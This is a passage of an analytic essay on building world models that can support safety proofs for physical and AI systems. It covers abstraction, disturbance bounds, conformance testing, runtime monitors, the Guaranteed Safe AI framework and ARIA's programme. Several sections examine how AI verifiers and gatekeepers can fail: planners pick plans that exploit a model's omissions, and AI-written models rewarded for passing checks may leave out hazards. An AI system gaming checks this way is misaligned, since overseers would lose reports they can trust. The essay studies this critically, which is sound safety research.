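The model rules out the last step by inertia, since start_heater changes only h. Planning researchers call the difficulty of accounting for such indirect effects the *ramification problem*. A modeller can add a variable for the pressure, a rule that heating raises it and a rule that high pressure closes the valve, but only if they know about the pressure.

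Existential abstraction certifies plan B as before, so the refinement loop stops at its first check. Checking all eight concrete states gives the same result. The loop would even classify a record of the real failure as spurious, because the concrete model has no step from (1,1,1) to (1,0,1).

If the concrete model had contained the pressure, dropping it would have been safe. A free input would have replaced it, so the abstract valve could have closed whenever the heater was on, and plan B would have failed the check. But a free input can only replace a variable that is already in the model. The geometry missing from Blocksworld, which Srivastava criticises, is the same kind of gap.

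### The premise about the world

A safety proof needs one more premise before it applies to the real tank. Let m be the map from each real situation to the concrete state that describes it. The premise has three parts:

- Every situation in which the world may start maps to an initial state.
- Whenever the world can go from situation w to situation w′ in one step, the model has a step from m(w) to m(w′).
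- Every situation that is really bad maps to a bad state.

In other words, the model must simulate the world. If it does, the induction for existential abstraction applies again, with the world in place of the concrete model. Every real run then has a counterpart in the concrete model, and that counterpart has one in the abstract model. The pressure makes the second part of the premise false.

Nobody can derive this premise from the model. Suppose one tank has a valve that closes under pressure and another has a valve that doesn't. The same eight-state model describes both, so the proof for plan B is identical, but its conclusion is true of only one tank. Determining which one requires evidence about the tanks themselves.

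People who verify physical systems openly acknowledge that a safety proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues used three theorem provers to carry a proof about a ground robot from a mathematical model to machine code. The proof still depends on the provers, a few other trusted programs, and assumptions about the environment, for instance that the brakes work and that other agents behave reasonably. Bohrer and colleagues call such assumptions about the environment "just as safety-critical as the control logic".

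### Letting the valve move at any time

The crudest way to support the premise is to give up inertia for the variables the model keeps. If the environment may open or close the valve after every action, the model has a counterpart for the real step from (1,1,1) to (1,0,1), and for any closure caused by rust, a passer-by or a second controller.

Plan B fails this check because the valve can close just after the plan tests it, or later while the heater is running. Every other plan that starts the heater fails for the same reason. The modeller has made no assumptions about the valve, and so cannot prove anything that depends on it.

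An *interlock* makes a proof possible again. Suppose a switch on the valve cuts the heater's supply whenever the valve is closed. Each step of the model then ends with an extra rule that sets h to 0 if v is 0.

| Event | (v, h) before the interlock acts | (v, h) at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Open_valve works | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| The heater starts | (1,1) | (1,1) |
| The pressure closes the valve | (0,1) | (0,0) |

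No step of any plan can end in (0,1), so even plan A is now safe when the power is off. But no plan can guarantee that the heater stays on, because the valve may close at any time.

The new proof assumes that the switch reads the valve's real position and that the relay behind it opens when it should, although relay contacts can weld together. It also assumes that the supply is cut at the same instant the valve closes, when the heater actually runs for a moment with the valve closed. These assumptions concern one switch instead of everything that could ever move the valve, and an engineer can test a switch thoroughly.

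Letting the model's variables change arbitrarily doesn't account for harms that those variables can't describe. If the pressure bursts the tank while the valve is open, the state is still (1,1), which counts as good. The third part of the premise is then false, even if v and h can change arbitrarily.

### Bounded disturbances

A less drastic option is to let variables depart from the model's predictions, but only within limits. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, happen to use a water tank as their example too. Its controller repeatedly chooses a net inflow f, which the model treats as an arbitrary number restricted by a test:

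−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Here x is the current water level, m is the maximum, and ε is the longest time before the controller runs again. The level rises by at most fε in that time, so it cannot exceed m.

The limit (m − x)/ε assumes that the actual flow equals the chosen one. A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), lets the physical effect of a command differ from the command by up to Δ. For the water tank, the controller would have to lower its limit to (m − x)/ε − Δ. If the tank has room for half a litre (m − x), the controller runs every second (ε), and Δ is 0.1 litres per second, then the highest safe inflow drops from 0.5 to 0.4 litres per second. The proof then covers all causes of deviation, even unforeseen ones, as long as their combined effect stays below Δ, which would exclude a burst supply pipe.

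Finding a value for Δ is the hard part. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, measured one for model ships in a laboratory pool. Their equations of motion account for inertia, drag and the thrusters, and a disturbance term covers the remaining force. Over about 100 trials with random thruster commands, they recorded the highest and lowest value of each component of this force and used the box between these extremes as the disturbance set, with separate boxes for still water and waves. They then ran simulations with disturbances drawn from the box to compute the region where another ship could be up to 2.5 seconds later.

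A model tugboat used these regions to determine when to evade a model drillship. In waves up to 3.5 centimetres high, it had no collisions in 8 head-on and 12 crossing encounters. With a monitor that predicted a single path for the drillship, it collided in 3 of 8 head-on encounters in waves. That monitor triggered the evasion about three seconds later on average.

Allowing for disturbances clearly helped, but the box was not a true bound. When Dietrich and colleagues later checked the 60 trials in waves, they found that the disturbance had left the box in two of them, though they point out that the ship may not have left its predicted region. Two in 60 is roughly what one would expect from chance. After 100 trials under constant conditions, the next one has about a 1% chance of setting a new maximum for a given component and a 1% chance of setting a new minimum. Even if the water never changes,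 the extremes of past data will eventually be exceeded. The method also assumes that conditions stay as they were during the measurements.

### Conformance testing

Choosing the disturbance set can also be left to an optimiser. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this in three steps:

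1. Start with an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome.
2. Add uncertain terms where the model may be wrong.
3. Find bounds on these terms that keep the predicted ranges as small as possible while every measurement still lies inside them.

The resulting model has *reachset conformance* with the data. Full reachset conformance would require the model's reachable set to contain, at each time step, every output the real system could produce then. Reachset conformance is weaker than simulation. Suppose two readings of a pendulum after a random push are either both 1 or both −1. A model that predicts either 1 then −1 or −1 then 1 is conformant, since both values are possible at both times, but it never reproduces a real sequence. Conformance is enough to show that the reading never reaches 2, but not to support claims about how one reading follows another.

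*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, but adds that one can only check it on the available samples, not prove it in general.

The brake experiment by Lützow and colleagues shows the method's appeal and its limits. They recorded a car brake on a test bench in eight cases that differed in temperature and in whether the brake was dry, wet or corroded. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds. They fitted the bounds to six of the cases, and the resulting ranges also enclosed the other two.

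Then they doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, as a late software update might. Pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old model no longer fully covered the measurements. To cover them, they had to raise the bound on one term in the pressure response from 1.30 to 1.71 and the bound on the torque error from 0.27 to 0.73. Because they chose the new bounds to fit this recording, the fit is little evidence that the model will cover the next one. They recommend widening the bounds by a margin based on engineering judgement until someone has measured the changed system, but state that this carries no statistical guarantee.

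Given enough data, the method does come with such a guarantee. If N test cases determine k bounds, the expected probability that the model covers a new case is at least

1 − k/(N + 1).

With six bounds and six test cases, the formula gives only 14%. The researchers say eight cases are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but useful guarantees would take many more. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) used more data, from a large KUKA industrial robot. With 200 test cases and seven bounds, the formula gives 96.5%, and the model covered about 98% of unseen cases. Each case covered half a second, so these figures are not the probability that the model stays right for a whole shift.

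The formula also requires the new case to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Lützow and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and say that the guarantees don't hold if operating conditions change. Suppose every test of the tank heats the water for five minutes, but the pressure moves the valve only after ten. The valve stays open in all the data, so the optimiser sets the bound on its movement to zero. More tests of the same kind would raise the stated confidence in the model without correcting this error.

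Testing parts separately can also miss a variable that connects them. Lützow and colleagues prove that conformant models of a system's parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, so engineers needn't test every combination of parts. But the theorem holds only if the description of how the parts connect is complete. An engineer could test the tank's heater and valve on separate benches and find that both models fit, even though the pressure that connects the heater to the valve is missing from both models and from the diagram that joins them.

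### Runtime monitors

No test before deployment can settle whether the model matches the real system, but this can be checked during operation. ModelPlex derives a formula from the verified model and evaluates it each time new sensor readings arrive. The formula compares the previous state with the current one, and it is true only if the model allows the step between them. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes this as checking whether the model can "reproduce or explain" the observed behaviour. As long as it can, the safety proof covers the run so far. If it can't, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to a fallback action.

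The ground robot of Bohrer and colleagues has two such checks. Let d be the distance to the nearest obstacle, V the robot's top speed and ε the longest time between decisions. The robot may drive only if d ≥ εV. At a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and with 0.2 seconds between decisions, it needs at least 10 centimetres of clear floor. If the driving software, which doesn't need to be verified, issues a drive command with less, the first check replaces the command with a stop. The second check compares successive distance readings. If the obstacle has come 30 centimetres closer in 0.2 seconds, an assumption about the environment must be false, because the robot can have moved at most 10 centimetres in that time.

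A monitor can replace a bad command before the motors receive it, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that this keeps the system safe if the environment behaves as modelled. But it can detect a departure from the modelled physics only through its effects, and by then, as Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time". The program of Bohrer and colleagues signals an error in that case. A fallback can be proved safe only if there is a limit on how far reality departs from the model, so a monitor still needs to be given a disturbance bound.

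In the tank example, the first reading that contradicts the model shows the valve closed while the heater is on. The monitor would detect the bad state but not prevent it. A pressure gauge would warn earlier, but only someone who had thought of pressure would have installed one.

A finer sensor on the valve might help even when the model leaves out what moves the valve. If the model includes the valve's angle and the sensor measures it, a slow drift from 90 to 80 degrees contradicts the model's assumption of inertia. The monitor can then switch off the heater without information about the cause. Whether this is early enough depends on how fast the valve moves and how long the pressure keeps rising after the heater stops. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper deals with a related problem, in which the monitor can't measure the true values directly and has to infer them from other readings over time.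 Its proofs cover uncertainty that the model includes, such as a sensor's known margin of error.

### What testing can guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest a simple way to include the risk that the world model is wrong. Suppose that a policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

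(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Tests can provide a value for ε. Suppose engineers compare the model with reality over 3,000 independent steps and find no violations. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.001. Over 1,000 steps, that bound guarantees only a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, that no violation occurs.

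| Independent test steps without a violation | Bound on ε at 95% confidence | Guarantee over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 99% |

A 99% guarantee thus takes about 300 times as many test steps as the system will later run. The 37% figure is only a lower bound, because the model may have no errors, and many errors would not lead to a bad state.

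The formula requires the chance of an error to be at most ε at every step, whatever has happened before, so a low average rate is not enough. If each step has an error rate of 0.001 but every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, the probability of an error-free run is zero.

Test steps are rarely independent either. At ten readings per second, 3,000 steps are one five-minute run of the tank. If the valve stays open for the first four minutes, it will probably stay open for the fifth, so the run is closer to a single observation than to 3,000. One run without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate per run is at most 95%. Ten such runs lower the bound to 26%.

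Independence between runs is easier to arrange, but it does not help if the system later runs under different conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. The record suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but that estimate stops being reliable once human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so one should assume the conditions will change.

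A planner can also put the system into new conditions itself, as it did when it switched off the tank's fan. Suppose human operators always heated the tank for five minutes, and a planner now has to warm more water at the lowest cost. It chooses one long heating run at night because that is cheapest. Nothing in the model counts against this plan, and the tests found no errors, but the valve closes on every run under the new plan.

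The way a planner selects plans can cause this. It compares many plans and picks the one that looks best in the model, and a plan can look best precisely because the model omits what is wrong with it. If one plan in a thousand benefits from such an omission, a tester who picks plans at random will pick it about once in a thousand tries, but a planner that ranks all thousand may pick it every time. More random tests would lower the engineers' estimate of ε without making the planner's choice any safer.

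One remedy is to keep the system within the conditions the tests covered. A timer that switches off the tank's heater after five minutes would prevent the failure, even if nobody finds out about the pressure. This works because the test records include heating time. If all the tests took place in winter and the records leave out room temperature, the same five minutes might be enough to close the valve in July.

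## What a world model for AI safety proofs must satisfy

A timer can keep one tank within the conditions its engineers tested, but an AI system used in new situations will leave its tested conditions, so its developers need a model that also covers situations nobody has tried. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument for *guaranteed safe AI*, an approach that requires a powerful AI system to come with a safety proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

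### The three parts of the framework

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The system itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier only has to check its behaviour or its individual outputs.

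Formally, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. This format is very permissive. Suppose the power to the tank's valve is on 90% of the time, and the modeller drops it. Three different versions of open_valve fit the format:

| What the modeller does with the power | Distributions for open_valve from (0,0) |
|---|---|
| Lets it take any value | Two: the valve certainly opens, or it certainly stays shut |
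| Averages over it | One: the valve opens with probability 0.9 |
| Deletes the condition | One: the valve certainly opens |

Only the first version over-approximates the tank. It better fits a separate clause in the definition, under which the world model should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, "conservatively overapproximated" if feasible.

The words "if feasible" make over-approximation optional, so a developer who finds it too hard can still meet the definition with a model that merely predicts well. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model doesn't have to be complete, since the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the setting. For example, a model of the tank can omit the indicator lamp but must include the pressure that pushes the valve shut.

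### The definition of a sound abstraction

A footnote in the same paper defines *sound abstraction*, a term the framework uses for its strictest kind of explicit world model. Let f be the concrete model's step, g the abstract model's step, and a the relation that assigns abstract states to each concrete state. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g.

The compositions here run from left to right, because the right-to-left order common in mathematics would feed abstract states into f, which accepts only concrete ones. The left side therefore means "step, then abstract", and the right side means "abstract, then step". Everything the left side produces must be among the results the right side allows.

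Take open_valve with the power off:

- Step, then abstract: the tank stays in (0,0,0), which becomes (0,0).
- Abstract, then step, with the power free: (0,0) leads to (0,0) or (1,0). This includes (0,0), so the condition holds.
- Abstract, then step, with the condition deleted: (0,0) leads only to (1,0). The real outcome is missing, so the condition fails.

This is soundness for safety, the opposite of what Bäckström and Jonsson mean by "sound". Existential abstraction always satisfies it.

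In the probabilistic case, the footnote gives each abstract state a single distribution over next states. If each concrete state has one abstract counterpart and "within" means set inclusion, merged states must agree on the probability of every abstract outcome. The two concrete states merged into (0,0) don't agree, because open_valve always works in one and never in the other. To over-approximate both, the abstract model must return a set of distributions, which the framework's general definition of a world model allows.

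### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers built them successfully. The last two columns give the results of the over-approximation test for each level.

| Level | World model | Does it over-approximate? | What a proof is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | No | No proof about effects is possible |
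| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Nobody can tell | It holds of the simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Only if a suitable model has enough weight | It gives a bound that depends on that weight |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Only if the experts check for it | It is as good as the audit |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Yes | It holds if the physics and the starting conditions are right |
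| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Yes, trivially | It holds everywhere, but few useful claims have such a proof |

A Level 1 simulator may predict very well on average, but average accuracy doesn't protect against a planner that searches for the plans the simulator gets wrong.

Level 2 replaces a single model with many weighted theories. Suppose one theory over-approximates the world and has weight w, and the average failure probability over all theories is p. That theory contributes w times its own failure probability to the average, so its failure probability is at most p/w. The true failure probability is no higher, because the theory over-approximates the world. If p is 0.1% and w is 10%, the bound is 1%. If w is only 0.1%, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. More computing time can bring the weights closer to what the data support, but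 if every theory leaves out the tank's pressure, w is zero.

At Level 3, experts can read the causal model and object to it, but they may still approve a model that omits a variable without bounding its influence. In the earlier example of the tank's cooling fan, an expert could compare the averaged failure rate of 3.9% per step with the logs and find it accurate. That rate was accurate under the old operator, but it becomes wrong when a planner switches the fan off. The definition of Level 3 doesn't require the auditor to ask what the rate depends on. A stricter audit would demand a range that covers every setting of the omitted variables, which would turn the model into an interval model.

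A Level 4 model comes with a proof that connects it to physics. Known physical theories seem accurate enough for anything present AI systems do, and the specification can forbid the system from leaving the conditions where those theories apply. But physics doesn't supply the starting conditions. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge modellers must infer from data. An over-approximation can start from a set of possible conditions, but that set must include the real ones.

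They also place hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high by their own definition. Even if an engineer's equations approximate an aircraft very well, they reach Level 4 only with a proof that links them to physical law.

At Level 5, one could prove that the tank's controller never sends a start command while the valve sensor reads "closed". The proof covers every possible sequence of readings, so it needs no model of what moves the valve, but it doesn't show that the sensor is right. A developer can mix levels in one system, treating sensors most strictly and people more loosely.

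The framework suggests modelling people nondeterministically. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a generally intelligent AI system, and probably one that nobody could read. A nondeterministic model instead includes a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them. The tank model, for example, could allow a passer-by to turn the valve at any moment, and the earlier proof with the interlock would still hold.

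### Can an over-approximation of society prove anything?

The most obvious difficulty with over-approximating people is that if a model lets everyone in a city do anything, it also lets them remove the interlock. Critics doubt that advocates can avoid this. Ammann (2025) answered several objections to the framework in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, replied that it was "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. Another asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology.

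Ammann distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without predicting the exact temperature, and that bound may be all the specification needs. But Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and research processes better than chatbots, and fits poorly where outcomes depend on particular individuals or where chaotic dynamics dominate.

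Chaos is a problem because small uncertainties grow quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles every second, it reaches about a metre after ten seconds and a kilometre after twenty. An over-approximation that includes every possible position remains correct, but soon includes collisions with everything nearby.

One answer is to prove safety only over short periods. In a design called *black-box simplex*, an advanced controller may act as long as the system stays in states from which a simpler backup controller can bring it to safety. The verifier needs to check only about two steps ahead before each decision, so the uncertainty has little time to grow. Much of the difficulty shifts to proving that the backup works from every one of those states, and that proof also needs a sound world model.

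Ammann's most detailed example concerns viruses. To show that a virus can't infect a person, one would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is harmless. Each check covers a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius, so it doesn't require simulating a whole body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

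Those rejections are ordinary false alarms. A harmful sequence that the test misses would be worse. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The test over-approximates infection by one route and omits this one, so its result is sound for a specification about the first route but not for one about harm in general.

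Omohundro, who co-wrote the framework, offers a different solution in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a verified device would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. The proof then doesn't depend on biology or on who sends the request. Like the tank's interlock, the device is a designed barrier that replaces a model of everything behind it. The board can still approve a harmful sequence by mistake, and the device restricts only the machines fitted with it.

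### Is verified physics out of reach?

Dickson's other objections concern the effort of modelling. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear. Collecting the data is also hard. A Google project took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proving DNA safe for humans would need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

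A commenter on Dickson's article called this a straw man, because the proposals mostly ask narrower questions, such as whether a machine can produce one of several known pathogens. Those questions don't require a simulated body, but settling for them means giving up the more ambitious proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues expect "immense computational complexity" in deriving models from physics. They hope to reduce it by stacking models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. If every layer is proved to soundly abstract the one below, the top layer soundly abstracts the bottom one, but this guarantee is lost if the proof for any layer is missing.

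Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot shows how engineers usually deal with difficult physics. The robot trained in simulation, where the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough to beat most people. Ammann uses this to show that a model can skip the microscopic detail, but adds that the springs come with no certified error bound. They predict the contact well, and a wrong prediction in table tennis loses only a point, but a proof based on them would hold only for the springs, not for the real rubber.

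Ammann would add a runtime monitor, which helps only if a departure from the model shows up before the harm.

Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince others that the model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. The framework's defenders respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets others check them. This is a good reason to write the model down, though doing so doesn't make it more accurate.

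Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That seems to establish less than they need. To succeed, a dangerous system only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything the system might do and everything that might happen in response.

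### Worst cases and best guesses

A worst-case model can also be a bad basis for decisions. Suppose the tank's power fails on one start in a thousand. The abstract model without q shows only that plan A can reach the bad state. An estimate would put the risk at 0.1%, which someone who badly needs hot water might accept. Engineers routinely rely on such estimates, and Dickson would find the framework much more reasonable if it were meant to give only rough estimates of failure rates.

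Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied to Dickson that the approach does not rely on a failure rate of zero, because the specification may involve probabilities of harm. The framework also allows a world model to combine the two kinds of uncertainty, with probabilities for some variables and only a set of possible values for others.

The power and fan examples suggest that a probability is reasonably safe for a variable the AI system can't influence, while a variable it can influence needs a range. The rate of power cuts stays the same whichever plan the agent picks, so the estimate of 0.1% remains valid. The planner controls the fan, so the fan's past use doesn't predict its future use. By this test, a more capable system needs more ranges, because it can influence more variables. Variables that an attacker controls also need ranges, since attackers look for the rare case.

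Developers can also have the planner rank plans by a best guess of their results, and have the verifier use a worst case to reject any plan it can't prove safe enough. A poor best guess then makes the chosen plan less useful but not unsafe. If the verifier rejects every plan, though, people must either do without the system or let it act without a guarantee, and they can't use the over-approximation to decide which is better.

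### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. ARIA originally planned to have frontier AI help experts build mathematical models of complex real-world systems. These models and proofs would together form a "gatekeeper" to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

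In November 2025, ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the plan. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the required skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models instead.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, which was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat interface. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

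Much of the difficulty with world models does not arise in cybersecurity. Program code is already a formal object, and a proof can assume that an attacker may send any message at any time, which over-approximates every attacker who can act only by sending messages. ARIA asks applicants to state their threat models and assumptions clearly. Attacks through channels missing from the threat model remain possible, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that some formally verified systems have been compromised by attacks that exploited the physical properties of their hardware.

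Verifying code also addresses only part of the risk in a physical system. Dickson's example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers formally checked its landing software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

The programme is still working on physical systems through its first-round projects. One of these covers pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before building its models. Such interviews are a sensible way to find missing variables, though they can't prove that a model is complete. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that, under the revised plan of May 2026, the programme hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme ends in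 late 2027.

Its planned modelling language is well suited to over-approximation. It should handle continuous and discrete systems, ordinary probabilities, and *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, however, Ammann expects that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. Consistency is a much weaker requirement, since leaving out the same variable can make two models agree.

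### World models written by AI

Having language models write world models would save most of the labour. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. They name predictive accuracy, which a good forecast needs, as one of the main challenges. For a safety proof, the model must also allow for outcomes to which it assigns a low probability.

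Delgrange proposes that agents write new models while they work. If a delivery robot found a corridor blocked, for instance, a language model would write a small program describing the changed warehouse in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. A model checker would test the program against the robot's specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program or divide the task differently. The robot would then act, collect new data and repeat the process.

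The model checker in this loop compares the program with the specification, not with the warehouse, so a program that omits forklifts passes the test for collisions with forklifts. Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model for successful checks during training, which could make such omissions more common, because a program with fewer hazards is easier to prove safe. The proposal's separate estimates of model error could expose these omissions where the robot has enough data, but they don't prove that the program over-approximates the warehouse.

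A more cautious part of the proposal builds on *safe policy improvement*. An agent keeps a set of world models that fit its data and changes its policy only if the change is provably an improvement in all of them. This guards against trusting one convenient model, if the set includes an adequate one. Delgrange notes that existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

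Researchers could test AI-written models for over-approximation. In their study of language models and simple games, Djaffal and colleagues counted how many models matched a reference exactly, so extra moves and missing moves were both errors. A test for a safety proof need only check that every step in the reference has a counterpart in the AI-written model. A program can check this completely for a small game, but for a warehouse it can check only the steps that someone has recorded.
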